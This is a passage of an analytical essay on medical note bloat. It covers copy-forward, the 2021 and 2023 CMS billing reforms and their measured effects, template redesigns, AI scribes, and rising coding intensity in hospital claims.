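Copying keeps true facts in view as well as false ones. Suppose a doctor stopped a patient's blood pressure drug five years ago because it caused fainting. If nobody has repeated the reason since, it may be in only one of hundreds of notes. A doctor who opens a single note, as the ophthalmologists typically did, will see the reason only if someone has copied it into that note, and might otherwise prescribe the drug again.

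Steinkamp and colleagues use the word "scatter" for information spread over many notes. Most types of note at Penn had a lot of either duplication or scatter. Daily progress notes repeated much of their text but kept most of the relevant information in one place, while telephone notes had little duplication but a lot of scatter. Operative notes had little of either.

Tsou and colleagues warn that if a hospital banned copying, doctors might introduce more errors by retyping important facts. They also cite a survey in which nearly 80 percent of physicians agreed that copying had improved documentation of the whole hospital stay and 82 percent wanted to keep it, though 25 percent thought it made mistakes in patient care more likely. Physicians save time by copying, so their answers are better evidence of what writers of notes want than of what readers need.

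The Taiwanese restriction had a small drawback of this kind. The share of discharge summaries that doctors finished within three days fell from 93.7 to 91.8 percent, then later recovered most of the way. A late summary can leave the next doctor without an account of the hospital stay. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether doctors had more trouble finding older information.

Some proposals would keep lasting facts visible without copying them. Hersh suggests letting doctors cite unchanging history with its source, while discouraging them from copying anything likely to have changed, such as physical examination findings. Tsou and colleagues recommend that software mark copied text and show where it came from, so readers know what to check. Steinkamp and colleagues would go further and give each patient shared pages that clinicians edit in place, with old versions saved for legal purposes.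 Hospitals have tried several such systems, but few use them.

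## The 2021 and 2023 reforms and how notes changed afterwards

The flat fee that CMS proposed in July 2018 was the most direct way to stop paying for documented elements. Levels 2 to 5 would all have paid the same, and doctors would have needed to document only enough for level 2. The table shows what this meant for established patients. Its figures come from Hollmann, Jagmin and Levy (2020), in *Evaluation and Management (E/M) Office Visits—2021*, an AMA presentation by three members of the group that designed the alternative. (Their figure for the single rate is a dollar below the one in CMS's own summary.)

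| Level | Payment in 2018 | Proposed payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $45 | $92 | +$47 |
| 3 | $74 | $92 | +$18 |
| 4 | $109 | $92 | −$17 |
| 5 | $148 | $92 | −$56 |

Doctors who mostly saw very sick patients would have lost money, and doctors who saw many minor problems would have gained. CMS estimated in the Federal Register (2018) that the single rate alone would produce a 12 percent gain for podiatrists and a 7 percent gain for dermatologists. The agency therefore proposed several corrections, which made the proposal more complicated. Ten specialties, including cardiology and neurology, would get about $14 extra per visit, primary care would get about $5, and doctors would get another payment for unusually long visits. Podiatrists would get separate codes with lower values. To help pay for these changes, CMS planned a 50 percent reduction for overlapping work when a doctor saw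 a patient and performed a procedure on the same day.

Hollmann and colleagues describe a comment letter signed by 170 organizations. The signatories were also frustrated by note bloat and wanted CMS to cut the documentation requirements, but they asked it to drop the combined rates and the extra payments. The AMA warned of harm to specialties that treat the sickest patients. According to the AAFP, family physicians resented getting a much smaller supplement than specialists.

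CMS withdrew the single rate in two steps. In November 2018 it postponed the rate to 2021 and limited it to levels 2 to 4, as Revenue Cycle Advisor's *Massive E/M changes slow down as CMS gives practices greater prep time* (2018) reports. A year later it restored separate rates for every level, according to SDAHO's *CMS Issues CY 2020 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2019). Most of the objections had been to the prices, and CMS could stop counting body systems without paying the same for every visit.

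### Decision-making or time

The AMA's group had started work on an alternative within weeks of the 2018 proposal. It held seven open calls, averaging more than 300 participants each, and ran five surveys. One of its principles was to remove documentation that patient care doesn't need. Another was to avoid deliberately moving money between specialties, so the group based the new criteria on Medicare's existing table of risks and its contractors' audit tools, hoping to keep billing patterns roughly the same.

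CMS's *Finalized Policy, Payment, and Quality Provisions Changes* (2019) adopted the result for office visits from January 2021. Doctors still take a history and examine the patient as far as is medically appropriate, but neither affects the billing level. That level depends on medical decision-making or on the total time the doctor spends on the visit that day, whichever the doctor chooses. The table gives the main criteria for established patients.

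| Level | Problems addressed | Data | Risk of treatment or testing | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One minor problem | Minimal or none | Minimal | 10–19 minutes |
| 3 | One stable chronic illness, or one uncomplicated acute illness | Any two tests or outside notes | Low | 20–29 minutes |
| 4 | Two stable chronic illnesses, or one that is getting worse | Any three tests or outside notes, or the doctor's own reading of a test, or a discussion with an outside clinician | Moderate, such as managing a prescription drug | 30–39 minutes |
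| 5 | An illness that threatens life or bodily function | Two of the three kinds of data listed for level 4 | High, such as deciding whether to admit the patient to a hospital | 40–54 minutes |

At least two of the three decision-making criteria have to reach a level, so the grade is still the median of the three. *E/M changes have led to more clinically meaningful documentation* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that the reform was extended to the other settings in January 2023. *Teaching the New Ways* (Zapolsky, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that it would affect about 85 percent of the relative value units in emergency medicine.

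The time option can pay doctors more for writing notes slowly. Under the old rules, only minutes with the patient counted. Now the minutes a doctor spends writing the note count too, if the doctor writes it the same day. A doctor who spends 26 minutes with a patient and four minutes writing the note reaches 30 minutes, which is level 4. A doctor who spends the same time with the patient but finishes the same note in two minutes can bill only level 3 by time. The time option gives doctors no reason to keep default text, however, because text from a template adds almost no time.

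### Scoring the same visits again

Both of the invented notes about a cold now qualify for level 2, because a cold is a minor problem, the doctor orders no tests, and rest and fluids carry minimal risk. The longer note's extra text added $102.14 to the payment under the old element count, but now adds nothing.

The invented note about diabetes and high blood pressure qualifies for level 4 with just ten words of its plan, which record that both illnesses are stable and that the patient should continue the current medication. Two stable chronic illnesses meet the level 4 criterion for problems, and managing prescription drugs meets the criterion for risk. The review of systems, the examination and the row of blood results are no longer needed for payment.

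Dealing with the sore calf would probably not raise the billing level either. A possible blood clot might count as a threat to life, but level 5 also requires high risk or extensive data, and ordering one scan meets neither requirement. The new rules removed one reason to fill the note with standard text that hides the calf complaint, but they give the doctor no new financial reason to notice it unless the doctor bills by time.

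The data criterion still involves some counting. Each different test a doctor orders or reviews counts as one item, and so does an outside note from each different source. Hollmann and colleagues say the designers wanted to emphasize clinically important activities over the number of documents, but still needed "counting rules" because reviewing documents is part of the work.

Suppose the doctor treating the cold also orders three tests, for influenza, COVID-19 and strep throat, and prescribes a cough medicine. The problem is still level 2, but the data and the risk are now level 4. The median is therefore level 4, which at 2020 rates pays $64.24 more than level 2. Medicare still requires the tests and the drug to be necessary. But a doctor who wanted to raise the level of a simple visit would now have more reason to order tests or prescribe drugs than to add to the note, and unnecessary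 tests can harm a patient more than unnecessary documentation can.

What the doctor writes can still raise a visit's billing level in some cases. The risk criterion covers treatments the doctor considered but did not choose, and nobody can see these unless the note mentions them. Coleska, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, give the example of visits for a minor muscle or bone injury, which used to count as level 1 or 2 but may now reach level 3 if the note explains why the doctor ordered no imaging or decided against a narcotic. Such an explanation is more useful to the next doctor than a record of a normal skin examination, but it is also fairly easy to put in a template.

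### Billing changed at once

*Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy, Hare and colleagues, 2022) compares the last four months of 2020 with the first four months of 2021, using Epic's logs for 303,547 physicians and other clinicians at 389 organizations.

| Level | Change in share of visits | Share after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.41 points | 38.5% |
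| 4 | +0.89 points | 40.9% |
| 5 | +1.85 points | 10.1% |

Use of level 5 rose by more than a fifth in relative terms. Apathy and colleagues found no meaningful change in note length or time spent in the EHR.

Billing levels shifted much more than average in some specialties. In a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute, Apathy reports that the share of visits dermatologists billed at level 4 rose from 22 percent to 34 percent. He roughly estimates that the shift in levels alone would raise payments for E/M visits by 12 percent for dermatologists, compared with 3 percent for primary care.

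Billing levels rose after histories and examinations stopped counting towards them, which is evidence against the idea that padding had been inflating levels on a large scale. If doctors had routinely used long histories and examinations to bill simple visits at level 4 or 5, their levels should have fallen, as the level of the longer cold note does.

A likely reason is that the old rules had also given some visits a lower level than their decision-making alone would have. Suppose a patient has worsening psoriasis and needs a new prescription, and the decision-making counts as level 4 under both sets of rules. If the dermatologist asked only about the skin and examined only the skin, the history and the examination might each have reached level 3. The old rules used the median of the three levels, which is 3, but the new level is 4. Dermatologists have little clinical reason to review other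 body systems, so they may have had many visits like this. If so, they had been missing higher payments that they could have collected under the old rules by padding their notes more.

The evidence is not conclusive because other things changed in the same month. The new definitions of decision-making are clearer and may be more generous, doctors gained the time option, and Medicare raised its payments for office visits. Some visits with padded notes may well have dropped a billing level while a larger number with brief notes rose.

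Coleska and colleagues found a similar shift after the 2023 change. They compared January to March of 2023 with the same months of 2021 and 2022 at five emergency departments in the northeastern United States. The share of visits coded at level 4 rose by roughly 7 percentage points and at level 5 by 1.5, while the share at level 3 fell by about 8. They call the fall at level 3 significant, but the interval they report, 0.14 to 1.31, is consistent with no change. Three different coding companies set the levels at these hospitals, so the habits of one company can't explain the result.

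As a control, they used critical care visits, whose billing rules had not changed, and found that their share of visits hardly changed. They conclude that the new rules caused the shift and that patients had not become sicker. The control is useful but limited, since critical care covers only the sickest patients. If fewer people with sprains and sore throats came in 2023 than during the pandemic, the share of level 3 visits would shrink, but the share of critical care visits might barely change.

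### Writing time fell by seconds

In *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023) studied 18,392 physicians in four specialties who used Cerner, Epic's largest competitor. They followed the physicians until the end of 2021, which gave them more time to adjust. The table compares documentation time per visit in the last four months of 2020 with the same months of 2021.

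| Specialty | Late 2020 | Late 2021 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 5.66 minutes | 5.43 minutes | −13.8 seconds |
| Internal medicine | 5.99 minutes | 5.72 minutes | −16.2 seconds |
| Cardiology | 4.39 minutes | 4.18 minutes | −12.6 seconds |
| Orthopedics | 2.53 minutes | 2.43 minutes | −6.6 seconds |

The reductions in documentation time were all between 4 and 5 percent. There were none in the first four months after the reform, and family physicians took about five seconds longer, perhaps because they were still learning the rules. Documentation time was already falling slightly before 2021, so the reform may not have caused the whole decrease. Only slightly more than half of the physicians in each specialty got faster.

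CMS had estimated that the reform would save only 19 seconds per visit, and internal medicine physicians came within three seconds of that. For a doctor with 20 visits a day, 19 seconds per visit adds up to about six minutes. Maisel and colleagues say the reductions were too small to be clinically meaningful. The savings may have been small because most of the text that the reform made unnecessary came from templates, so doctors had spent little time writing it.

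### Length kept rising

The longest national series comes from Epic Research, which analyzed 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians. The average note grew from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023, an increase of 8.1 percent.

Most of this growth came after the first year of the new rules. The average was 4,709 characters in September 2020, 4,727 a year later, and 4,877 in September 2022. One could read the flat first year as a small success, since notes had long been growing. Over the three years they grew by about 2.7 percent a year, half the rate that Rule and colleagues measured in Oregon between 2009 and 2018. If notes had grown at the Oregon rate, the average in April 2023 would have been about 5,400 characters.

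The monthly figures give little reason to credit the reform, though, because average note length was also flat in the second half of 2020, before the reform took effect. The series has no earlier years to show the previous national trend, and data from one academic medical center are a poor substitute for national data.

Time per note fell by 11.1 percent over the same three years, from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes, even as notes grew longer. Software may have been supplying more of the text. But Sam Butler, an Epic physician who worked on the study, suspected that the researchers had happened to catch a period of faster writing, according to the Journal of AHIMA, a magazine for health information professionals.

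### The 40 percent who shortened their notes

Epic Research also compared each clinician's average note length in 2020 and 2023, and found that about 40 percent had shortened their notes. Those whose notes shrank most came from many specialties, which Epic Research takes as a sign that clinicians in nearly any specialty can write shorter notes.

A clinician's average can change for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as a new job, sicker patients or a year with many telephone visits. Some clinicians will therefore have a lower average in the second year even if the rules have no effect. Similarly, if a large group of people each toss ten coins twice, about 41 percent of them will get fewer heads the second time by chance alone.

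Epic Research then ranked the clinicians by how much their notes had changed and divided them into ten equal groups. The most extreme groups look much as they would by chance.

| Group | Average note in 2020 | Average note in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth whose notes shrank most | 5,315 characters | 3,733 characters |
| The tenth whose notes grew most | 3,601 characters | 5,688 characters |
| All ten groups | 5,056 characters | 5,282 characters |

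The clinicians whose notes shrank most had notes of ordinary length in 2020 and very short ones in 2023. Those whose notes grew most had very short notes in 2020 and fairly ordinary ones in 2023. Sorting clinicians by how much their notes changed picks out those who had an unusual average in one of the two years. Some of the first group may really have rewritten their templates, but they can't be distinguished in the table from clinicians who had an odd year.

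A better comparison would sort clinicians by something decided beforehand, such as whether their employer had replaced its templates. Alternatively, researchers could sort clinicians using half of their notes and measure the change in the other half, which would remove the part of the problem caused by chance differences in which patients came in.

Averages for whole organizations are less subject to chance because they rest on many more notes. Thirty organizations shortened their average note by at least 5 percent, and 167 lengthened theirs by at least that much. In the organizations with shorter notes, the share of text from template tools fell from 59.6 to 57.2 percent, while the copied share rose very slightly, from 15.2 to 15.4 percent. Epic Research writes that these organizations reduced their use of both template tools and copying, but its table supports this only for template tools.

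Nearly 90 percent of clinicians spent less time on each note in 2023 than in 2020. Individual luck can't explain a share that large, so something must have affected almost everyone. It could have been faster software or the new rules, or notes could have taken unusually long at the start of the comparison, which was the first spring of the pandemic.

### Less effort on the review of systems

An AMA editorial responding to Apathy and colleagues argued that note length and EHR time are imperfect proxies for the burden on doctors, according to Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022). It called for interviews and for studies of note quality.

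For *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (2025), Maisel, Thombley and colleagues surveyed 87 primary care physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in March 2022. They asked how the new rules had changed the time and effort the physicians spent on each part of the note.

| Part of the note | Less | No change | More |
|---|---|---|---|
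| Review of systems | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Present illness and examination | 41% | 56% | 2% |
| Assessment and plan | 5% | 68% | 27% |

Among the 64 physicians with usable EHR logs, note time fell from 31.55 to 30.39 minutes per visit. This decrease of just under 4 percent is close to the national result. The figures are several times Cerner's because UCSF counted pauses of up to a minute as note time. Maisel and colleagues report a p value of 0.051 for the decrease, but this matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.10. Physicians who reported saving effort were no more likely than the others to have saved measurable time.

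Both results could be right. Leaving out a templated review of systems saves only seconds, but a doctor may still be glad not to have to think about ten body systems. The physicians also said their notes had shifted somewhat from billing towards clinically relevant text, with their average rating rising from 5.7 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

Maisel and colleagues included the assessment and plan as a comparison that the reform did not target. But the reform made decision-making the main basis for payment, and doctors record most of their decision-making in the assessment and plan. More than a quarter of the physicians reported putting more effort into them. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift towards the task that pays. Doctors could also have used the time they saved to explain their thinking, as the reformers had hoped. We can't tell from the survey which explanation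 is right, because nobody rated the notes.

The question also named the CMS changes and asked what they had done, which may have led respondents to credit them. UCSF had trained its physicians thoroughly in the new rules, and the training may have caused some or all of the effect. The AMA, which designed the rules, funded the study, and three of the study's authors work or have worked there.

### When someone changed the template

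The largest decrease in note length came at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania hospital system that revised its standard emergency department note in January 2023, at the same time as the rules changed. *New Coding Guidelines Reduce Emergency Department Note Bloat* (Marshall, Strony and colleagues, 2023) analyzed nearly 1.7 million notes from February 2018 to June 2023. Six months after the change, the average note was 872 words shorter, a reduction of more than the length of a typical Oregon office note.

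Removing 872 words did not change the time clinicians spent on documentation, so writing those words must have taken almost no time. This supports the assumption in the small model of billing incentives that templates reduce the effort of adding an element to almost zero. Shorter notes would mainly benefit their readers, whom the study did not test.

Billing may not have been responsible for all 872 words in Geisinger's result, because the new template also followed general advice on good documentation. The study also had no comparison hospital, though a random fluctuation of that size across so many notes is very unlikely.

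A similar attempt in primary care had much less effect. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record-Based Intervention on Documentation Practices* (2024) describes an academic medical center that introduced new office templates and a short online course in 2021. The study compares late 2020 with late 2021 for 64 clinicians at nine clinics. Time per appointment fell by 0.84 minutes, or 7.8 percent, but note length did not change significantly.

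Clinicians at these clinics could keep their own templates, and many did. Of the 75 reasons clinicians gave for not using the new office template, the most common was that they preferred their own (34), and 15 were that they hadn't known it existed. Notes did get shorter among clinicians who used a new template, compared with those who didn't. However, clinicians counted as users even if they used one only once, and those who try a shorter template may already want shorter notes.

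Templates can also shorten notes without any change in the rules. *A Prescription for Note Bloat* (Kahn, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) reports the multicenter trial with medical residents that Rule and colleagues cite. Interns at four academic hospitals heard a lecture on documentation and got an optional new template for daily notes, which replaced automatic imports with prompts, such as one for the pertinent laboratory results. Faculty graded 200 notes from late 2013 and 199 from spring 2014, when the old billing rules still applied.

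Average note length fell from 361 to 265 lines at the three hospitals that counted lines, and interns signed their notes more than an hour earlier in the day. The share of notes that included only relevant results rose from 29 to 63 percent. Graders rated the later notes higher on all nine parts of a standard quality scale, but they knew which notes came from which period, and they agreed poorly with one another. The interns had several more months of experience by spring, which could have improved their notes even without the template.

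The differences between hospitals suggest that the template mattered. At the University of California's hospitals in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at least 90 percent of the later notes used it, and notes got shorter. At San Diego, only 21 percent did, and length did not fall. Interns there were used to importing results so that they could read from the note on rounds, and the template arrived late in the year, after they had settled into a routine. At the University of Iowa, interns used the template for 79 percent of notes, but quality did not improve significantly.

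*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (2023) reports an even larger effect at a three-campus hospital system, where new templates for general medicine patients cut note length by an average of 40 percent.

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Setting | Had element counting ended? | What happened to the template | Note length |
|---|---|---|---|
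| Offices using Epic nationwide | Yes | Each organization decided | No meaningful change |
| Nine primary care clinics | Yes | New one, optional | No significant change |
| Interns at four hospitals | No | New one, optional, used in 70% of notes | About 25% fewer lines |
| Geisinger emergency departments | Yes | Standard template replaced | 872 fewer words |

Notes got much shorter where most of them used a new template, whether or not the billing rules had changed. Changing the rules alone did little to shorten them. The comparison is rough because hospital notes differ from office notes, and hospitals that shorten their notes are more likely to publish the result than hospitals that try and fail.

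### Why notes stayed long

Butler's explanation, in the Journal of AHIMA, is that the profession had taught a generation of physicians that long notes were essential for the highest pay and that short ones risked no pay at all. Apathy thinks clinicians may simply need time to change a writing style they developed over years.

The small model of billing incentives predicts much the same result without assuming habit. Before 2021, an extra element could raise the payment, so a doctor who cared about income would add it. Afterwards it couldn't, but the doctor would still leave it in the template, because that took no effort and removing it meant work for somebody. At the center with nine primary care clinics, a group of 22 people met about once a week from October 2020 to May 2021 to redesign the notes. If each meeting lasted an hour, that is more than 600 hours of staff time.

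Notes did not get shorter after the reforms, but this is therefore only weak evidence that billing requirements hadn't lengthened them, since notes would also have stayed long if templates still contained text added for billing.

Distrust of insurers may also have kept notes long. Butler says many physicians suspect that payers won't accept shorter notes, and would need to see a few months of unchanged payments before believing otherwise. The billing data are some evidence against this, since organizations that feared audits would hardly have started billing more visits at level 5 within four months. But the people who choose the codes are often not the people who write the notes. A coding department can learn a new table in an afternoon, and software can calculate the level, while thousands of doctors would each have to change their own templates. Apathy and colleagues also suggest that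 organizations can change billing processes faster than they can change how clinicians work.

The reform left other reasons for long notes in place. Malpractice law stayed the same, and hospitals still wanted a record of everything. *Neonatal informatics* (2024), a review of computing in the care of newborns, argues that much of the problem "may be self-inflicted." Its example is the daily note in neonatal intensive care. Staff used the note as a shared memory for stays that lasted months, and continued to do so after the EHR made this unnecessary.

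New text may also have replaced old text. The UCSF answers suggest this, with less effort going into the review of systems and more into the plan. None of the national studies measured the parts of the note separately, so they would have missed such a swap. If it happened, notes of the same length could be more useful than before.

The evidence fits billing having a modest effect on note length better than it fits billing explaining all of the excess or none of it. Geisinger removed a lot of text when the new rules allowed it, so some of that text was probably there for billing. The interns in Kahn and colleagues' study cut a quarter of the text from their notes while the old rules still applied, so much of the text had never been necessary for payment, or at least nobody had checked whether it was.

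### The pandemic, patient access and the missing control group

All the national studies use 2020 as their baseline, which was an unusual year in medicine. Patients had postponed visits or moved them to telephone and video, and the mix of problems doctors saw was changing from month to month. In the Cerner sample, family physicians went from about 44 visits a week in late 2020 to about 49 in late 2021. A busier doctor may write less about each patient regardless of the billing rules.

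In April 2021, federal rules under the 21st Century Cures Act began requiring that patients get prompt electronic access to their notes. This could have lengthened or shortened notes, since some doctors may have added explanations for patients and others may have cut jargon or sensitive remarks. The change came in the last month of Apathy and colleagues' study and in the middle of the longer studies.

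The biggest weakness is that no national study had a control group. The new rules took effect for all office visits on the same day, so there were no unaffected offices to compare. Hospital notes could have served as a partial control, because the old rules applied to them for two more years. If office notes had grown more slowly than hospital notes at the same organizations during 2021 and 2022, and growth in hospital notes had then slowed in 2023, the evidence for the reform's effect would be much stronger.

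Follow-up is also short. Epic Research's series ends 28 months after the office reform and four months after the extension to other settings. More recent publications barely extend the follow-up. The UCSF survey dates from March 2022, the emergency department billing data end in March 2023, and Geisinger's notes end in June 2023. Doctors who trained entirely under the new rules, and never learned to count body systems, had barely begun to write notes by then.

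## AI scribes and coding software

An AI scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. Templates had already made standard wording almost effortless to add, and scribes do the same for wording specific to the patient. In the small model of billing incentives, this removes most of the remaining effort that kept notes short. But scribes spread after the billing rules stopped counting items of history and examination, so much of the extra text no longer increases payment.

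Hospitals also buy coding software, which reads patient records, including notes and laboratory results, and proposes billing codes. In a fall 2024 survey of 43 nonprofit hospital organizations, 60 percent were testing or fully using AI scribes and 45 percent autonomous coding software, according to *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026).

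### Length and writing time

Studies disagree about whether AI scribes lengthen notes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) followed 100 attending physicians in Stanford's emergency department for 13 months. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 emergency departments run by Inova, a health system in Virginia. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026) observed 12 general practitioners in the Netherlands for two days without a scribe and two days with one.

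| Setting | Use of the scribe | Text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford emergency department | 18.2% of 10,344 visits | 690 fewer characters per note | 73 seconds less writing |
| 14 Inova emergency departments | 8.6% of 315,242 notes | 722 fewer characters typed by hand | No difference in editing |
| Dutch general practice | 264 consultations before, 271 after | Patient's account 15% longer, plan 57% longer | 43 seconds less writing |

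Wong (2026) summarizes another study in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*. In this quality improvement project, scribe use was again associated with longer notes and modestly less writing time.

The Inova figure reflects less typing by clinicians because the software typed for them, but the finished note could still have been longer. The editing time also leaves out the first draft, where a scribe should save the most time.

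At Stanford, doctors decided at each visit whether to turn the scribe on, and they tended to use it for simpler cases. Those patients were younger and had less urgent needs, and 30 percent of their visits were by video, compared with 10 percent of visits without the scribe. Notes averaged 9,442 characters with the scribe and 11,087 without it. Adjusting for the doctor, the patient and the care area shrank this gap from 1,645 characters to 690, or about 6 percent of a typical note. The true effect could be even smaller, because doctors may have chosen easier cases in ways the adjustment missed.

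Preiksaitis and colleagues tested for this problem, mainly in their results on time. Time spent on tasks that a scribe shouldn't affect, such as entering orders, hardly differed between the two groups, which is somewhat reassuring. They also shuffled the labels showing which of each doctor's visits had used the scribe, and the time savings disappeared. But shuffling also breaks any link between the scribe and easy cases, so this test is less helpful than it sounds.

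The Dutch design avoids most of this selection, since the same GPs used the scribe for most of their consultations during the second period. But the study covers only four days per doctor, and GPs may write differently when someone is watching. With the scribe, plans became 57 percent longer but contained only 18 percent more items, so each item took up about a third more text. The notes recorded 20 percent fewer symptoms, even though the section with the patient's account got longer.

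The results may conflict because the scribes replaced notes of different lengths. Stanford's emergency notes were already about twice as long as the average outpatient note in Epic Research's national series. Dutch GPs never had to document for Medicare and probably wrote much shorter notes. A medium-length AI draft would therefore shorten Stanford's notes and lengthen the Dutch ones.

The products differ too. Stanford used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, which fills four sections of the doctor's existing template, while Inova used a scribe from Abridge. Each company decides how detailed its drafts should be, and the language models may tend to write longer drafts because of their training. Cutting an overlong draft takes time, so most doctors will probably leave it alone. The product's default could then matter as much as the hospital template did at Geisinger.

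Payment is a weaker explanation for the Dutch result. The plan section grew most even though the Netherlands doesn't use Medicare's billing levels, so plans can get long without an American billing incentive. In the United States, readers could easily mistake the same growth for a response to the 2021 rules, which base payment on decision-making.

### Copying and errors

Scribes seem to reduce copy-forward. At Inova, 9.4 percent of notes written with a scribe contained copied text, compared with 18.3 percent of other notes. The new standard template that Inova introduced at about the same time is unlikely to explain the difference, because clinicians without the scribe used it too. However, clinicians chose when to use the scribe, and they may have left it off for patients with long histories, whose notes are more likely to contain copied text.

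Less copying doesn't necessarily mean less repetition. If a patient describes the same knee pain at three visits, an AI scribe may write three differently worded paragraphs about it. Studies that measure redundancy by matching words would miss most of this repetition, so they will tend to make AI scribes' notes look less repetitive than they are.

A fresh draft can repeat a mistake from an old note only if someone says it during the visit, but it can also introduce new mistakes. Most of the Dutch GPs said the summaries were not always accurate and that they had to adjust nearly every one. Several reported that essential information or risk factors were sometimes missing, and almost all said the software did not summarize the physical examination correctly. The recent flight in the invented note about the sore calf is the kind of risk factor that could be left out.

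These are the impressions of 12 GPs, and nobody used recordings to count the errors. They also knew they were trying out a new tool and may have checked it more carefully than they would after a year of use. One GP worried that summarizing a visit helps a doctor think it through, and that doctors who only edit a summary might lose that benefit.

### Billing levels for visits

A scribe can raise the billing level of a visit without anyone inventing anything. A busy doctor might not mention rejecting a treatment, which can count towards the level, but software that heard the conversation can write it down. Advisory Board (2026) adds that scribes often suggest codes that physicians would not have included on their own, and that doctors who spend less time writing may see more patients. (Doctors who bill by time may lose a little, because they spend fewer minutes on the note.)

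Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. Advisory Board cites a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which physicians with a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year, or $250 a month. *Administrative AI* (2026), the nonprofit Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a workshop it held with hospitals, insurers and software companies, gives a much higher figure. After one multihospital system adopted a scribe, its level 5 visits rose by 5 percent and its level 4 visits by 7 percent, which brought in an extra $1,004 per provider per month.

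At Medicare's 2020 rates, moving a visit from level 3 to level 4 added $34.28. To earn an extra $1,004 a month, a doctor would need to move about 29 visits, or between one and two every working day. An extra $250 would take about seven visits a month. Both seem possible, but the $1,004 figure comes from a report on customers' returns from Suki, which sells AI scribes and has a strong incentive to publicize its more successful customers. The figure also appears in coverage of the institute's October 2026 report, including *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). This is the same result from the same hospital system, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

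According to *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026), the October report concludes more broadly that AI is likely to make American health care more expensive and wasteful unless government and industry leaders intervene together. It argues that the tools that spread fastest are those that fit a system paying for volume and complexity.

Caroline Pearson, who directs the institute, told STAT (2026) that investors, insurers and providers at the workshop had agreed in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity." Hospitals have an interest in denying this, so the admission is some evidence that it is true. But Pearson also told Axios that there was not yet good data for 2025, so participants were presumably relying on what they had seen in their own organizations.

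Some of the rise in coding levels may correct earlier undercoding, as part of the rise after the 2021 reform probably did. If doctors still leave some of their reasoning out of their notes, a scribe that records it would legitimately raise levels again. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* notes that hospital executives have a fiduciary duty to maximize payment by legitimate means.

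### Secondary diagnoses in hospital bills

The largest sums in the dispute are payments to hospitals, which don't depend on billing levels. When a patient stays in a hospital, the doctors bill for their visits and the hospital bills separately for the stay. Insurers usually pay the hospital a fixed amount that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group, a category based mainly on the reason for admission and any major procedure. Many of these groups have a higher-paying tier for patients with complications or other serious conditions. The 2021 and 2023 reforms did not change this system.

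One qualifying secondary diagnosis is generally enough to reach a higher payment tier, so hospitals can profit from searching the record for one. Suppose a chart contains 30 borderline findings, each with an independent 3 percent chance of supporting such a diagnosis. A human coder with time to check ten of them will find at least one diagnosis in 26 percent of charts (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Software that checks all 30 will find at least one in 60 percent. The hospital's bills go up even though the patients are the same, and every diagnosis could be defensible.

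Wennberg and colleagues looked for such a pattern in claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. They work with the insurers' national association and its data company. At the 10 percent of hospitals where complexity grew most, the share of admissions in a higher tier rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the other hospitals.

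Something probably did change at the hospitals in the first group, because their numbers climb fairly steadily from quarter to quarter. Sorting hospitals by how much they changed can exaggerate the change, as it did with Epic Research's clinicians. But if the only cause were an unusually low first quarter and an unusually high last one, the quarters in between would be roughly flat.

It is less clear that AI caused the rise. Wennberg and colleagues infer its role from the timing, and describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant adoption. But the share in the fast-growing group had already reached 54.2 percent by the last quarter of 2023, so more than half of the rise came before they expected AI to have an effect. They also cite federal auditors who found a sustained shift towards higher-severity Medicare stays from 2014 to 2019, when human coders did most of the coding.

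Their most detailed example is anemia from blood loss after childbirth. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30 percent, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that coding changed more than patients' health did.

That seems right, but transfusions are a poor test of whether the diagnosis was correct. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* also examines whether they are a good test. At the other hospitals, 8.2 percent of maternity patients had the diagnosis and 1.1 percent got a transfusion, so most women with the diagnosis don't get one at either group of hospitals. The other hospitals' rate of about 8 percent is also a rough benchmark. If it is correct, the fast-growing hospitals were missing half of their cases in 2022, and roughly half of the later rise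 was catching up while the rest went beyond the benchmark.

An audit by one insurer provides stronger evidence of inflation. At a hospital system with extreme growth, the diagnosis rose from 2.9 percent of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5 percent two years later, and fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met clinical criteria. Even so, nearly 4.7 percent of patients (20 percent of 23.5) could have truly had the condition, which is more than the 2.9 percent originally recorded. The software, or whatever else caused the change, may have added some real cases along with many doubtful ones. The insurer picked this system because it was an outlier, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

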